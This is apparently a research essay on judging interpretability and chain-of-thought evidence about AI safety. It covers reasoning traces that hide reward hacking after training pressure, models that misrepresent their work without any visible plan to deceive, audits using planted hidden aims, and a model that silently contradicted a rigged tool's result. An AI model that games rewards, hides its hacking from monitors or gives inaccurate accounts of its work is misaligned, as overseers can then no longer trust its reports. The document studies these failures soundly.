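Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew by the same 26%. The reasoning would have mentioned 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. The number of mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, so most of the 61% drop must have come from something else, such as shorter discussions of each hack or fewer mentions in reasoning about honest solutions. Someone who judged the model by its wording would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

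For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which counts against the possibility that such wording fades as training goes on. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one small run of each kind.

Anthropic also had an accident like Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to training pressure in about 8% of episodes. That doesn't show that the pressure changed the reasoning, but it weakens any argument that the model is safe because its reasoning looks harmless.

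Reasoning can look harmless without such an accident. *Why do models task game?*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that when models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. A typical trace only announces a summary of the work. It is unclear how often this reflects an intention to deceive and how often a careless habit, but a rater looking for a plan would approve the trace either way.

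### Claims and the baselines they need

The right baseline depends on the claim. Each test in the table supports a narrower claim than the one in the first column.

| Claim | Baseline | What a pass would license |
|---|---|---|
| "This feature represents deception" | Random features, and features with related labels, steered at the same strength | Changing this feature affects deception more than a similar disturbance does, in the situations tested |
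| "This description shows what the model knows" | A description written from the text alone, and one from the same verbalizer on a model without the knowledge | The description contains information that came from the model's activity |
| "This trace shows why the model acted" | Reruns that change a different step of the trace or task | The step that the trace credits affected the action in this case |
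| "The model's reasoning has become more honest" | The rate of bad behaviour, measured without the reasoning, and a run whose training can't see the reasoning | Openness about bad behaviour increased, and not just the wording |
| "Reviewers understand the system" | Reviewers who see the same cases with shuffled explanations or none | The explanations help these reviewers predict the system's behaviour in similar cases |
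| "The audit found no hidden aim" | The same auditors and tools on models with planted aims and on models without them | The auditors would probably have found an aim like the planted ones |

External auditors without access to a model's weights can't use steering, but they could still test some claims about why the model acted. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking in closed* describes a method that works on models such as GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers change one of an agent's actions and see how the distribution of final outcomes shifts. Suppose a trace suggests that a model cheated because it had opened a file of test answers. Auditors could rerun the task many times from that point, with and without the file. If cheating drops from 80% of runs to 20% without the file, but stays near 80% when they remove an unrelated file, they have good evidence that the test answers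 mattered.

For the last claim in the table, testing auditors on planted aims measures their success rate, which is more useful than their confidence in a report. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim before the audit. If the auditors find 80% of planted aims and never raise a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance to about 2%. But if the 80% comes from only ten models, the true rate could be as low as 44%, and a clean report would then lower the chance only to about 6%. Real aims may also be harder to find than planted ones.

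### The value of a plausible lead

Researchers who use these tools can reply that they treat a plausible explanation as a hypothesis to test, not as proof. In that case, rater generosity wastes time but needn't lead to false conclusions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, report that early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They looked for such data and found it, so it hardly matters here whether the descriptions would have passed a blind rating.

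Generous ratings can still waste a lot of time. Suppose an NLA produces 200 worrying descriptions, of which 10 point to real problems, and reviewers approve 90% of those 10. If they also approve 60% of the others, they will have 123 leads to test. If they approve only 10% of the others, they will have 28. They find nine real problems in both cases, but the generous reviewers have to run more than four times as many tests.

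The reply works less well for reassuring explanations, because they can end an investigation, whereas a worrying explanation gives people a reason to run another test. In one of Anthropic's audits, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

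A second test, which traced how features influence an output, confirmed that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool's result. This explains where the number came from, but not why the model did not mention the conflict.

The evidence that the model hadn't planned to deceive was therefore mainly that the earlier descriptions didn't mention deception. In the same paper, when Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. If the NLA can miss a thought the model has just written down, it could also miss a plan to deceive. To judge how strong this evidence is, the researchers would need to run the NLA on cases where they know the model planned to deceive, and count how often the descriptions reveal the plan.
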